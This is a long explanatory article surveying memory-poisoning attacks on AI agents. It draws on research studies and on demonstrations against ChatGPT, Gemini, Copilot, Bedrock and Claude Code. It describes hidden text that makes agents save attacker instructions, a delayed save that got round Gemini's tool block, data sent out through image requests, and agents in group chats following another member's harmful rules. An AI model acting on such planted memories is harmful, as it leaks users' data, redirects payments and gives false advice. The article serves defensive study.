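| Full conversation history | 100 | 60 | 35 |
| List of notes | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Searchable past conversations | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 80 | 85 | 0 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack success did not decline steadily between the first session and the hundredth, which the memory systems' designs explain. Ordinary conversation removes nothing from a list of notes, and a full history loses its oldest text only when it outgrows the context window. The tested version of Mem0 still merged new facts with old ones and resolved contradictions, but everyday chat is unlikely to contradict a hidden instruction about tax conversations.

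Success rates varied widely around these averages. When the researchers shuffled the same 100 ordinary sessions into 20 random orders, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for the searchable store and 33 for the full history. The largest possible standard deviation for a percentage is about 50, so with the searchable store many orderings must have succeeded or failed almost every time. With the full history, success was complete in 14 of the 20 orderings and much lower in the other six. Whether an old entry works for a particular user therefore depends a good deal on what else the agent has stored and in what order.

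The sample was also small. Each design had 20 test cases, four for each subject, so one case moves a result by five percentage points. Piet and colleagues wanted to measure what a well-informed attacker could achieve, so the attacker knew the agent's system prompt and memory design and refined the email automatically for each subject and design. The lower GPT-5 results give some idea of how the attack performs when the emails were refined against a different model, though the team expects that refining them against GPT-5 would raise those results.

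### Entries that lead to more entries

The false memories described so far were single entries that a user could in principle find and delete. Some agents also save records of how they completed tasks, and one false record can lead to more. DataInterpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT framework, stores the request and the steps it took whenever it judges a task successful. When a similar request arrives, the software gives the model the stored records as examples to follow.

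Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false success records in this store. Each one described an ordinary job, such as cleaning a dataset, but included an unsafe step, such as skipping a validation check or uploading files to an outside address. In tests with GPT-4o, a few of these records made up a large fraction of what the agent retrieved for harmless tasks. The attacker needed no trigger phrase, because a similar task was enough to retrieve the records.

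The way the agent learns can then make the problem worse. After each successful task, it adds the new request q and its steps R to the store:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

If the agent copies the unsafe step and the task still appears to succeed, the software saves a second record containing that step. The second record describes work the agent really did, and it would remain even if the attacker's original record were deleted.

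Planting false memories is harder in MemoryGraft than in the email attacks, because the agent has to run code from a document, such as a project's README file, that builds the poisoned store. MemoryGraft is therefore better evidence of how false experience affects an agent once stored than of how easily an outsider could plant it.

Other attacks are designed to keep the planted text in memory for longer. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary planted instructions on an agent that keeps only its most recent text, and new text pushed the instructions out, as expected. They then built entries that made the agent bring the hostile text back into its context in every round, and these remained present throughout more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. In tests with a searchable database of 3,000 entries, the agent stored about 240 copies of the hostile text, compared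 with about 100 for ordinary attacks, and roughly 23 of the 50 entries returned by a search were hostile.

The database result followed 300 rounds of tasks designed to send the agent to the hostile page, which is far more exposure than most users would have. The attack succeeded much less often when the agent condensed its history. It worked in about 77 percent of rounds when the agent kept its raw history, but in about 12 percent when it wrote reflections on its experience and 3 to 15 percent when it distilled the experience into lessons. *Zombie Agents* does not regard condensing as a defense, because an instruction that survives it may become a general rule for the agent to follow.

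Poisoned entries can also multiply when the attacker has not designed them to. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compared the memory store after each session with its earlier contents, so they could tell an original poisoned entry from later ones that repeated it. New poisoned entries can arise in two ways. If an agent follows a false rule about invoices and sends one to the wrong place, the memory system may save a record of that. The memory system can also rewrite a harmless entry to include the hostile text.

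This happened in all five memory systems. When agents retrieved hostile text in a later session, the retrieved entries included later copies in 18 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the system. The range was 37 to 63 percent when the researchers had refined the text for each system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make a false instruction look like an established requirement. Agents that retrieved the refined text also acted on it more often, which fits that explanation, but better wording could also account for the increase.

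### Effects over dozens of tasks

MemoryDojo also counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in the sessions after the poisoned one. The left half of the next table covers task sequences from one kind of work, such as banking, with refined text. The right half covers sequences that mix four kinds of work, run after the researchers loaded the long harmless history. The results are percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna, and a sequence counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once.

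| Memory system | One kind of work: later tasks affected | One kind of work: sequences affected | Mixed work with history: later tasks affected | Mixed work with history: sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 | 71.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 30.1 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 46.3 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 39.8 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 29.8 | 66.7 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

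Small risks per task add up. With Memora and a long history, about one later task in 19 went wrong, but the mixed sequences average 22 sessions, and in nearly half of the sequences the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once. One success may be enough if the planted instruction is to redirect a payment.

The table also shows how much a full store weakens an attack. Part of the drop comes from the change to mixed work, because a false rule about banking seems less relevant to a travel booking. In some systems, the harmless history accounts for more of it. Letta retrieved hostile text in 55.7 percent of later tasks with mixed work alone, but in only 7.9 percent when the history was added first. With that history, its agents never did what the attacker wanted. In tests on agents that work with health records, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly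 found that existing legitimate memories greatly reduced the effect of an attack. A new user with an almost empty store may therefore be at more risk than someone who has used the agent for a year.

The effect also fades with time in most systems. In the mixed sequences without a history, four of the five systems had fewer affected tasks more than 30 sessions after the poisoning than in the first ten. In Letta, about 15 percent of tasks were affected throughout. Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the model's input, so an entry stored there does not have to rank above others in a search. Yang and colleagues suggest that an existing history influences what Letta puts there, which would explain why the effect lasted longest in Letta in one experiment and was absent in the other.

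A check made just after the agent reads hostile text would miss much of the manipulation. With Mem0 and refined text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9.7 percent of the poisoned sessions but in 21.0 percent of later tasks. In all five systems, the refined text had a greater effect on later tasks than on the poisoned session, partly because the researchers had selected it for its later effects. Unrefined text had a greater effect on the poisoned session.

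Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary examined the delay in 2,614 simulated attack runs, which one of them described in an article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site. The runs covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering, and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass tests that examined one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. An agent could also look worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect. These findings support testing agents over whole sequences of tasks, but the article gives no success rates and does not name the models, so it cannot be used to estimate how often late effects occur.

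### Months of use by real people

A hundred sessions is more than three months for someone who uses an agent once a day and perhaps a week for someone who uses it constantly. The simulations ran their sessions one after another, so they are weak evidence about processes that depend on the calendar. A false entry in one of OpenClaw's daily notes, for instance, would stop loading automatically within days, but it could last indefinitely if the background process moved it into the permanent file. ChatGPT's background process rewrites notes as they become outdated, which could remove a false entry or make it look more authoritative.

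The simulated users also followed scripts, so they did not wonder why a confirmation had failed to arrive or check the settings for a wrong address. The traveller might do both. Or she might correct only the result, by telling the agent the right address, and the outcome would then depend on the memory system. A system that only adds facts would keep both addresses and could return both the next time she asked about the agency.

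Piet and colleagues also chose when the dangerous subject came up. They always had the user mention tax or health at a set point, whereas a real user might do so the next morning or never. They cite a survey in which 49 percent of chatbot users with self-reported mental health conditions used the chatbots for therapeutic support, so at least some people raise such subjects. How often that happens after an agent has read a hostile email is unknown.

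Over a long enough period, the model is likely to change while the store stays the same. When Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories directly into the store, 69 percent of the behavioural ones still influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to related requests, although the model would have refused to save many of them. An entry saved by a less cautious model could therefore keep working after the user switches to a more careful one.

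## Has this happened to products people use?

Researchers have planted false memories in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and dozens of companies have tried to plant flattering memories about themselves in their readers' assistants. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a victim who lost money or data because of a planted memory. The researchers' demonstrations, usually in their own accounts, show that the attacks can work on these products, and the companies' attempts show that somebody wants to use them on other people, but neither confirms that anyone was harmed.

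### ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. The memory feature was about a month old. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

In June, Rehberger sent a more alarming demonstration, which he later published as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user of ChatGPT's Mac app asked about an untrusted page or document, hidden text in it made the assistant save an instruction as a memory. From then on, in every new conversation, the app sent everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered to Rehberger's server. It did this by requesting an image, which could be invisible, from a web address that contained the text.

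OpenAI already checked such image requests in the web version, but the Mac app shipped without the check. The company fixed the app in September 2024. This blocked the route by which data left, but Rehberger pointed out at the time that a web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues planted 24 false memories on the ChatGPT website in spring 2026, which suggests that this remained true.

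Google generally stops Gemini from using sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processes an outside document. Rehberger got around this by delaying the save, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text made Gemini end the summary with a friendly question and wait for an ordinary reply before saving the false memories. When he answered, Gemini treated the save as his own request and recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. It later repeated the false age. MPBench includes this technique as its "conditional command" class.

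Google received the report in December 2024 and rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger's post does not mention a fix. The rating is partly justified, since the user must open the document and keep chatting, and Gemini shows a notice with a link whenever it saves something. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual can still be significant.

### Agents with access to bookings, email and code

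The next demonstrations involved agents that could take actions as well as talk. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a test of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The team built a travel chatbot that could read websites and book and cancel trips, and gave each user a separate memory. At the end of a session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to the agent's instructions for the user's next session. Developers can keep such summaries for up to a year.

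In the test, a user gave the chatbot a link to a hostile page. The reply looked normal because the page's hidden text targeted the summary, not the conversation. Several days later, the user returned to book another trip. The chatbot made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it used to read web pages.

Unit 42 does not regard this as a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent it by switching on the platform's filter against hostile prompts. The researchers deliberately left the filter off and give no results with it on, so the test applies to developers who skip the optional protections. In April 2026 the team found a simpler problem in AgentCore, Amazon's newer platform for agents, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. The starter kit created access rights so broad that any agent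 in a customer's account could read and poison the memory of every other agent. Amazon said nobody should use those automatic rights in a live system.

By 2025 OpenAI had also added barriers around memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected account such as Gmail in a chat, it could no longer use memory in that chat. It also could not open a web address that an attacker had placed in memory. The security company Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connected account afterwards, as described in *ZombieAgent*, which is unrelated to the *Zombie Agents* paper.

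When a user shared a hostile file, ChatGPT saved two rules. One made it open a particular email from the attacker before answering each message and do what the email said. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Because the instructions were in the mailbox, the attacker could presumably change them by sending a new email.

Radware also altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, and the assistant then gave harmful advice. Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware gives no details of the medical test or of what the fix changed. A fix that only blocked outgoing data would not prevent this, because false medical facts can lead to harmful advice without any data leaving the account.

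Microsoft's assistants had the same combination of weaknesses. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes using a document and a one-word reply to plant a memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Whenever he later discussed a password or code in a new conversation, Copilot displayed a preview page that sent it to his server. Hostile documents could also make Copilot delete memories, which could hide an attack or remove a user's real preferences. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025. It blocked the route for sending data out on 5 March 2026, nearly five months after Rehberger's first report. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24299 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

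Rehberger argues that makers concentrate on the routes by which data leaves because software can enforce a block there, while no reliable method stops a model from following hidden instructions. He thinks the memory fix was probably more training and filtering, which would make the attack harder but not impossible. In August 2026 the security company Varonis published another way to attack Copilot, this time the consumer version. Web content could plant lasting memories, and ending login sessions did not necessarily remove them, according to PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*. Microsoft had patched the flaw before Varonis published it.

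### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, keeps a MEMORY.md file for each project. The version that Cisco tested in its MemoryTrap research loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. The attack started when a programmer gave Claude Code a common task, setting up a project downloaded from the internet. The agent offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the programmer agreed. A script in one package then rewrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed a general setting so that the attacker's text accompanied every message, and turned memory back on if the programmer had turned it off.

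Cisco then asked the agent where to store an API key, a secret that gives a program access to an outside service. The poisoned agent recommended writing the key directly into a source file, where anyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning. It would have given the same advice in every project, even after a restart.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem, because a memory file no longer has the same authority. Anthropic also said that it intentionally lets users and scripts running under their accounts change memories and settings, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. This is a reasonable objection to treating MemoryTrap as a way to gain access, because a script that can rewrite memory files can usually also copy documents or steal passwords.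 But changing memory also gives the attacker influence that persists after the user deletes the package and that resembles ordinary advice.

### A scenario without a product

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article by Faizan that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026, describes a company travel assistant that reads a web page about flight delays. Hidden text on the page names a fake emergency booking service, and the assistant saves it as a fact. When a user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake service.

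The scenario is plausible and closely resembles the swindler's false address for the traveller's agency. But Faizan did not attack a named product, and he labels the example a concept. His short simulation picks out the memory with fixed text patterns rather than a language model, so the outcome follows from how he wrote the program. TechRadar reported in the headline of *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* that the effect could last for months, but that period is part of Faizan's scenario and he did not measure it.

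### Companies that plant recommendations

The best-documented attempts on real users come from ordinary businesses. In a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic, published in February, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts designed to write promotional content into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies spanned 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing, and food and recipes.

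Most major assistants accept links that open a new chat with a message already filled in. Some websites put such a link behind a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The message asks for the summary, but it also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which the reader probably does not notice. The most aggressive examples tried to save entire product descriptions in the assistant's memory. Companies can do this without technical skill, because a free software package called CiteMET provides the code, and website plugins do the same job.

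The company writes the request itself, so the assistant receives the text as a message from the user rather than as text hidden in a document. Defenses that look for commands inside web pages and emails are therefore less useful here, although an assistant could still ask for confirmation before saving anything to memory.

This is manipulation for profit. The company doesn't steal a password, enter an account, run hostile code or receive the user's data. It uses a feature that is open to anyone, and the user clicks the button. The company deceives the user by offering a summary while hiding the second request, which may still break consumer law. Microsoft found real businesses, not hackers or scammers, behind every case, and it compares the practice to adware and to tricks that push a site up the search results.

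The figures are for attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The number of companies involved is probably higher than 31, because a review of email traffic misses any button whose link never appears in an email.

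### What a planted recommendation could do

Microsoft illustrates the danger with invented cases. In one, a finance director clicks a summary button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant favours the provider named in its memory, and the company signs a contract worth millions. In another, a small-business owner asks whether to put the firm's reserves into cryptocurrency. The assistant's memory lists a trading platform as the best choice for investments, and the assistant plays down the risk.

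A milder version of these cases is plausible, since false memories about a user's preferences often influenced the answers in laboratory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. But a note that calls a website trustworthy has less influence than an invented preference, and an assistant that consults several sources may still give balanced advice. Purchases are probably the most exposed, because people often accept a recommendation when the options look similar. A slightly worse invoicing program costs each customer little, and nobody would report it as an attack.

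Health advice is more serious, and several of the prompts that Microsoft found promoted health sites. An assistant that prefers a clinic's website may repeat the clinic's view of a treatment it sells. Microsoft adds that many such sites have comment sections and forums, and that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there. An attacker could then exploit a memory that a marketing department planted by posting on the site. The altered medical history in Radware's test is more dangerous, because an assistant that is wrong about the patient can give bad advice even from good medical sources.

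### How OWASP and MITRE classify it

Two widely used security catalogues now include the threat. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, includes Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* uses the MemoryTrap attack as its example. Its author co-leads the ASI06 entry and also worked on MemoryTrap at Cisco. OWASP considers the main danger to be that corrupted content stays available and the agent continues to trust it, so the entry covers hostile text in summaries and settings as well as in memory files.

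MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, groups them by the attacker's goal. It lists memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000), a form of AI Agent Context Poisoning, under persistence, which means keeping a foothold after the first contact. Microsoft classified the summary buttons under both this entry and the one for prompt injection, because the memory is written through the planted message. A company can use either catalogue to check whether it has considered the risk, but neither measures how often attacks occur, and an entry is not evidence that criminals are using the method.

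### What attackers did with OpenClaw

Add-ons for OpenClaw, called skills, offer some evidence of what attackers choose to do when they have access to an agent. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill called devinism, which presents itself as the first AI religion. Its installer writes text into two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs, and that text may remain and keep loading after the skill is deleted. Another skill told the agent to check a website every four hours for new instructions and to spread the skill to others. Devinism's author called it benign, and VirusTotal thought the other skill was probably an art project or a social experiment, but both changed agents' standing instructions outside a laboratory.

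Criminals mostly used simpler methods. By early February 2026, VirusTotal had examined more than 3,016 skills and found malicious features in hundreds of them. One publisher was responsible for 314. In the example VirusTotal analysed, the set-up instructions led users to install a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. ClawHub, the marketplace for skills, then added automatic screening. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had passed the screening between February and May, two of which stole data from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

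A thief who can persuade someone to run a program has little reason to plant a memory in an agent and wait. Planting a memory is more useful to an attacker who can only give the agent something to read, or who wants to influence many of its later decisions. Marketers want that kind of lasting influence, which may be why companies were the first to use the method.

### Why victims would be hard to find

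O'Flaherty (2026) reports in the November IT Pro article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most known examples come from researchers. The evidence from OpenClaw is consistent with this. Accidental leaks between customers, such as those at Sage and Meta, do not contradict it because they are not attacks.

But few organisations could have noticed an attack. Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot was on by default, and as late as April 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation, changes to it left no entry in the audit logs that security staff use to reconstruct incidents. Rehberger criticised this combination. By June, Microsoft said that the logs recorded memory updates and that security staff could search for them. If an attacker changed an employee's Copilot memory before then, a company investigating the incident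 may find no record of it in the logs.

Delay makes the connection harder to see. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that untrusted material becomes very hard to trace once it mixes with trusted data, because it looks like part of the system's normal reasoning. If the traveller paid a swindler whose address her agent had saved weeks earlier, she would see an ordinary case of impersonation, and her bank would probably record it as one. The case would count as memory poisoning only if someone opened the memory file and asked where the address came from.

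None of this shows that hidden attacks are common. Microsoft found 50 promotional prompts in only two months of review, so it would probably also have found a large criminal campaign that used similar links. Such a review would not catch instructions hidden in the body of an email or document, which is how most of the researchers' attacks arrived. The makers of assistants are better placed to find these, since they could search stored memories for known hostile entries and count the affected accounts, but none appears to have published such a count.

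## How can one user's input change another user's results?

Many organisations give a whole team one agent with one memory store, an arrangement known as shared memory. What one employee tells the agent can then change the answers a colleague gets, whereas a false memory in an agent with a single user misleads only that user. A shared store can also expose private details, but a colleague can get a wrong answer even if the store holds nothing private and nobody meant any harm.

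### Why teams share a memory

EHRAgent, a research system that answers questions about patients' records, is a good example of why sharing is useful. A doctor asks how long a patient stayed in intensive care, and the agent writes a short program that finds the answer in the hospital's database. It then saves the question together with the code that answered it. When a nurse asks something similar, EHRAgent reuses the closest saved records as examples, much like DataInterpreter in the MemoryGraft experiment, so the model receives:

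(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

Here q is the nurse's question, each Rᵢ is the saved solution to an earlier question qᵢ, and k is the number of records retrieved. The model tends to imitate the old solutions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes a shared store as necessary in a hospital, because one staff member's questions help the agent answer those of other staff.

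Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured the benefit of shared memory using 20 simulated users whose agents carried out tasks on websites. Some agents could reuse only their own user's past work, while others could also reuse lessons from other users' work. When users had no experience of the website, sharing raised the share of correct steps from 43.1 to 47.2 percent. The gain shrank to 1.3 points when users had experience of the right website for about half of the tasks, and disappeared when they had it for nearly all tasks. Sharing therefore helps newcomers and people doing unfamiliar work much more than experienced users, who take on the same risks for little benefit.

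### A colleague who plants records

An attacker can exploit the model's tendency to imitate old solutions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that needs no access to the memory store or to other people's questions. The attacker is an ordinary user, such as a hospital employee, who wants the agent to answer every question about patient A with patient B's data. He asks about patient A and adds a false claim that leads the agent to look up patient B. The agent then saves its mistaken reasoning. By the end, the saved questions look ordinary, and only the solutions saved with them are wrong. A doctor who later asks for patient A's prescriptions gets patient B's.

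The team tested EHRAgent on two databases of real hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. They also tested a shopping agent in a simulated web shop and an agent that answers multiple-choice exam questions. For each hospital database and for the shop, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones from other users, then asked 30 new questions about the attacker's chosen patient, medicine or product. The exam test was smaller. The results are percentages averaged over nine targets.

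| Agent and data | Model | Attack questions that produced a false record | Later questions answered the attacker's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Hospital, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Web shop | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Web shop | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Average | | 98.2 | 76.8 |

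The last column covers all three stages of memory and applies only to questions that mention the attacker's target. On other questions, the hospital and shopping agents did about as well as before, so most colleagues would notice nothing, but the exam agent's results fell by 10 points.

EHRAgent saves every completed question because a doctor usually cannot tell whether an answer is right. The shopping agent, whose users can judge success more easily, saves only successful tasks, but the attack still worked. If an agent relies on its users to judge its results, an attacker can presumably approve their own records.

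The MINJA attack depends on users sharing a memory store. Personal assistants such as ChatGPT keep a separate memory for each account, so an attacker could not plant records in another user's memory just by asking questions. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking questions.

### When the store already holds genuine records

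In January 2026, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense* described MINJA's conditions as idealised and tested the attack on a health-record agent with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The test used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false claim. With an empty memory store, the attack succeeded in 62 percent of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama. When the store already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67 percent on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

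The agent in these tests retrieved only three records, so genuine records could easily crowd out false ones. When it retrieved ten and the attacker asked four times instead of twice, the attack's success rate rose again to 38 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent on Llama.

The criticism of MINJA is only partly fair. Its experiments did include ordinary questions from other users, but none of these mentioned the attacker's target. A genuine record about a patient is likely to be one of the closest matches to a new question about that patient. The two such records in the January study may therefore have provided much of the protection, and a new patient would have no such records.

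Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions. On MIMIC-III, raising the number from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. On eICU the rate fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent, and in the web shop it hardly changed. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so the agent may retrieve records about other patients instead of the false ones.

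The January team expects the attack to be very difficult in a working hospital, where the system would hold millions of records instead of the six in their experiment. But a search returns the closest few records however many there are, so the extra records protect patient A only if enough of them resemble the questions that staff ask about patient A. Dong and colleagues searched by comparing meanings, while the January team counted how many characters separate two questions, which favours records containing the same patient number.

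### Group chats

Some agents help several people at once in a group conversation on Slack or Discord. The conversation serves as shared memory, which the agent rereads for each request. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) tested what happens when one member tells the agent to follow a harmful rule for everybody, such as adding the attacker's link to all reminders.

Researchers turned 111 existing test tasks for airline bookings, office work and Slack into group tasks, and ran one attack alongside one ordinary task. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action while serving another user. This happened in 84.9 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4 percent with GPT-4.1, 51.0 percent with GPT-4.1 mini and 18.8 percent with GPT-4.1 nano. A filter that scans messages for hostile instructions lowered these rates, but Sonnet 4 still followed the attacker in 56.3 percent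 of cases.

The same models resisted indirect prompt injection well. When the researchers hid standard attack text in tool outputs for the Slack and office tasks, it worked less than 4 percent of the time. Training models to distrust tool outputs does not help in a group chat, where a message from another member is a legitimate instruction. Patlan and colleagues think models separate the roles of developer, user and assistant but keep poor track of which user said what.

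One harmful rule can also affect several tasks. When five tasks ran at the same time, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. The researchers also attacked two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, on a private Discord server. Continua put a planted link in another member's reminder after the researchers got around its safeguards. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to another account.

To prevent this, the researchers used a small model to group users by task and showed the agent only messages from the current task's group. No attack from outside a group succeeded with this sorting in place. But the share of Slack tasks that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 81.3 to 66.7 percent, because sorting mistakes hid messages that people needed. Results for office work and airline bookings changed by about three points or less. The sorting doesn't stop an attacker who is working on the same task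 as the victims.

### Wrong results without an attacker

Suppose an analyst asks a hospital's agent how many patients it admitted last year, and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent writes code for that period and saves it. On 1 March 2026, a colleague asks the same question but means the previous calendar year, January to December 2025. The agent retrieves and reuses the saved code, which counts from March 2025 to February 2026. His total leaves out January and February 2025 and includes January and February 2026. He can't tell from the answer that the agent used somebody else's definition.

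This is cross-user contamination, in which a harmless entry saved for one user makes results wrong for another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, a different team from the one behind MemoryDojo, use a version of the "last year" case to introduce the problem. They measured it by running each later task twice. In the notation used earlier, M is the store before the first user's request, M′ is the store after it, and U′ is the later user's request:

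Without the first user's entry: y⁻ = G(U′, R(U′, M))

With the first user's entry: y⁺ = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the person who asked for it: 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for MURMUR's Slack workspace. They matched each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject. They kept only tasks that the agent solved correctly without the entry, so they could attribute a failure to the entry. They ran every pair three times, using agents based on GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of runs that the entry contaminated.

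| What carries over | Example of a harmless request | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Count microbiology cultures as lab tests | 59.3 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| Data transformation | Round costs to the nearest dollar | 68.9 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| Procedure | Count each patient once, however often a procedure was repeated | 44.4 | 63.6 | 66.7 |
| Overall | | 59.6 | 70.7 | 57.4 |

The low Slack figure for data transformation makes sense, because a different format rarely makes a plain text message wrong. Differences between the other cells deserve less weight, since some cells are based on only three conventions.

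### Rewriting entries before saving them

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by having GPT-4o rewrite each interaction before it was saved. The rewritten version kept the basic question and the steps that solved it, and left out personal definitions, formatting rules and working habits. If the model could not separate the two, the software did not save the interaction.

The rewriting reduced contamination from 57 to 6 percent on Slack, from 71 to 33 percent on eICU, and only from 60 to 41 percent on MIMIC-III. The Slack agent remembers conversation, so removing the sentence that states a convention leaves nothing to copy. The hospital agent also saves code, which the rewriting did not clean properly.

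In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration rate had changed and wanted only the size, without a plus or minus sign. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Rewriting the saved question removed the user's remark about the sign but left the code unchanged. A later user who asked for the change itself got 26, the range of all the readings, when the correct answer was −1.

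The remaining damage depends on how much the agent copies. Rounding is usually a single instruction in the code. Rewriting reduced contamination by data transformations from 67 to 7 percent on eICU, but only from 69 to 47 percent on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of MIMIC-III, where more than half of the queries combine three or more tables. Such code is harder to write from scratch, so the agent relies on the saved example. Procedures are the hardest to remove because they affect the whole program, including which tables it joins and in what order. Rewriting reduced contamination by procedures only from 64 to 50 percent on eICU and from 44 to 41 percent on MIMIC-III.

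Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could save a cleaned description of the task and write new code each time. That would remove inherited conventions, but agents would also lose the ready-made solution, which is most useful on complicated databases. The team measured how much contamination the rewriting removed, but not how much useful experience it also removed.

### Why a wrong answer is worse than an error

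Contamination sometimes made the hospital agent's code crash or find nothing, so the user got no answer. At other times the code ran normally but returned a wrong result. Wrong answers made up 59 percent of the failures on MIMIC-III and 98 percent on eICU. Code that carries an unsuitable convention is more likely to break on MIMIC-III, the more complicated database, so contamination was more dangerous on eICU.

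A wrong but believable count of patients is harder to notice than a missing answer, which would prompt the user to try again or ask a person. He may put the count in a report and find the error only if another source disagrees. He cannot check for a convention he has never heard of, and the analyst who introduced it cannot warn him, because she got the answer she wanted and does not know that her definition is in the memory store. Some contaminated answers are easier to catch. For example, one user wanted visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who asked for a number got the word "nonzero".

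### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and no one appears to have directly repeated the experiment with a current model. The contamination rates of 57 to 71 percent are also close to a worst case, because the hospital agent retrieved four of the only five entries in its store and the researchers deliberately made the later questions resemble the earlier ones. The rates therefore describe what the agent does after it retrieves a colleague's convention. With a large store, it would often retrieve something else.

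Later work suggests that current models still lose the conditions attached to a request. In *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), a study of notes from harmless conversations, 15 percent of GPT-5.6's notes about a permission turned it into a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94 percent of notes by Claude models. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that models tend to correct a planted fact that conflicts with what they already know, whereas planted preferences and instructions lasted through all ten turns of the test without fading. Neither study tested how one user's notes affect another user, but a colleague's convention is much more like an instruction than a false fact.

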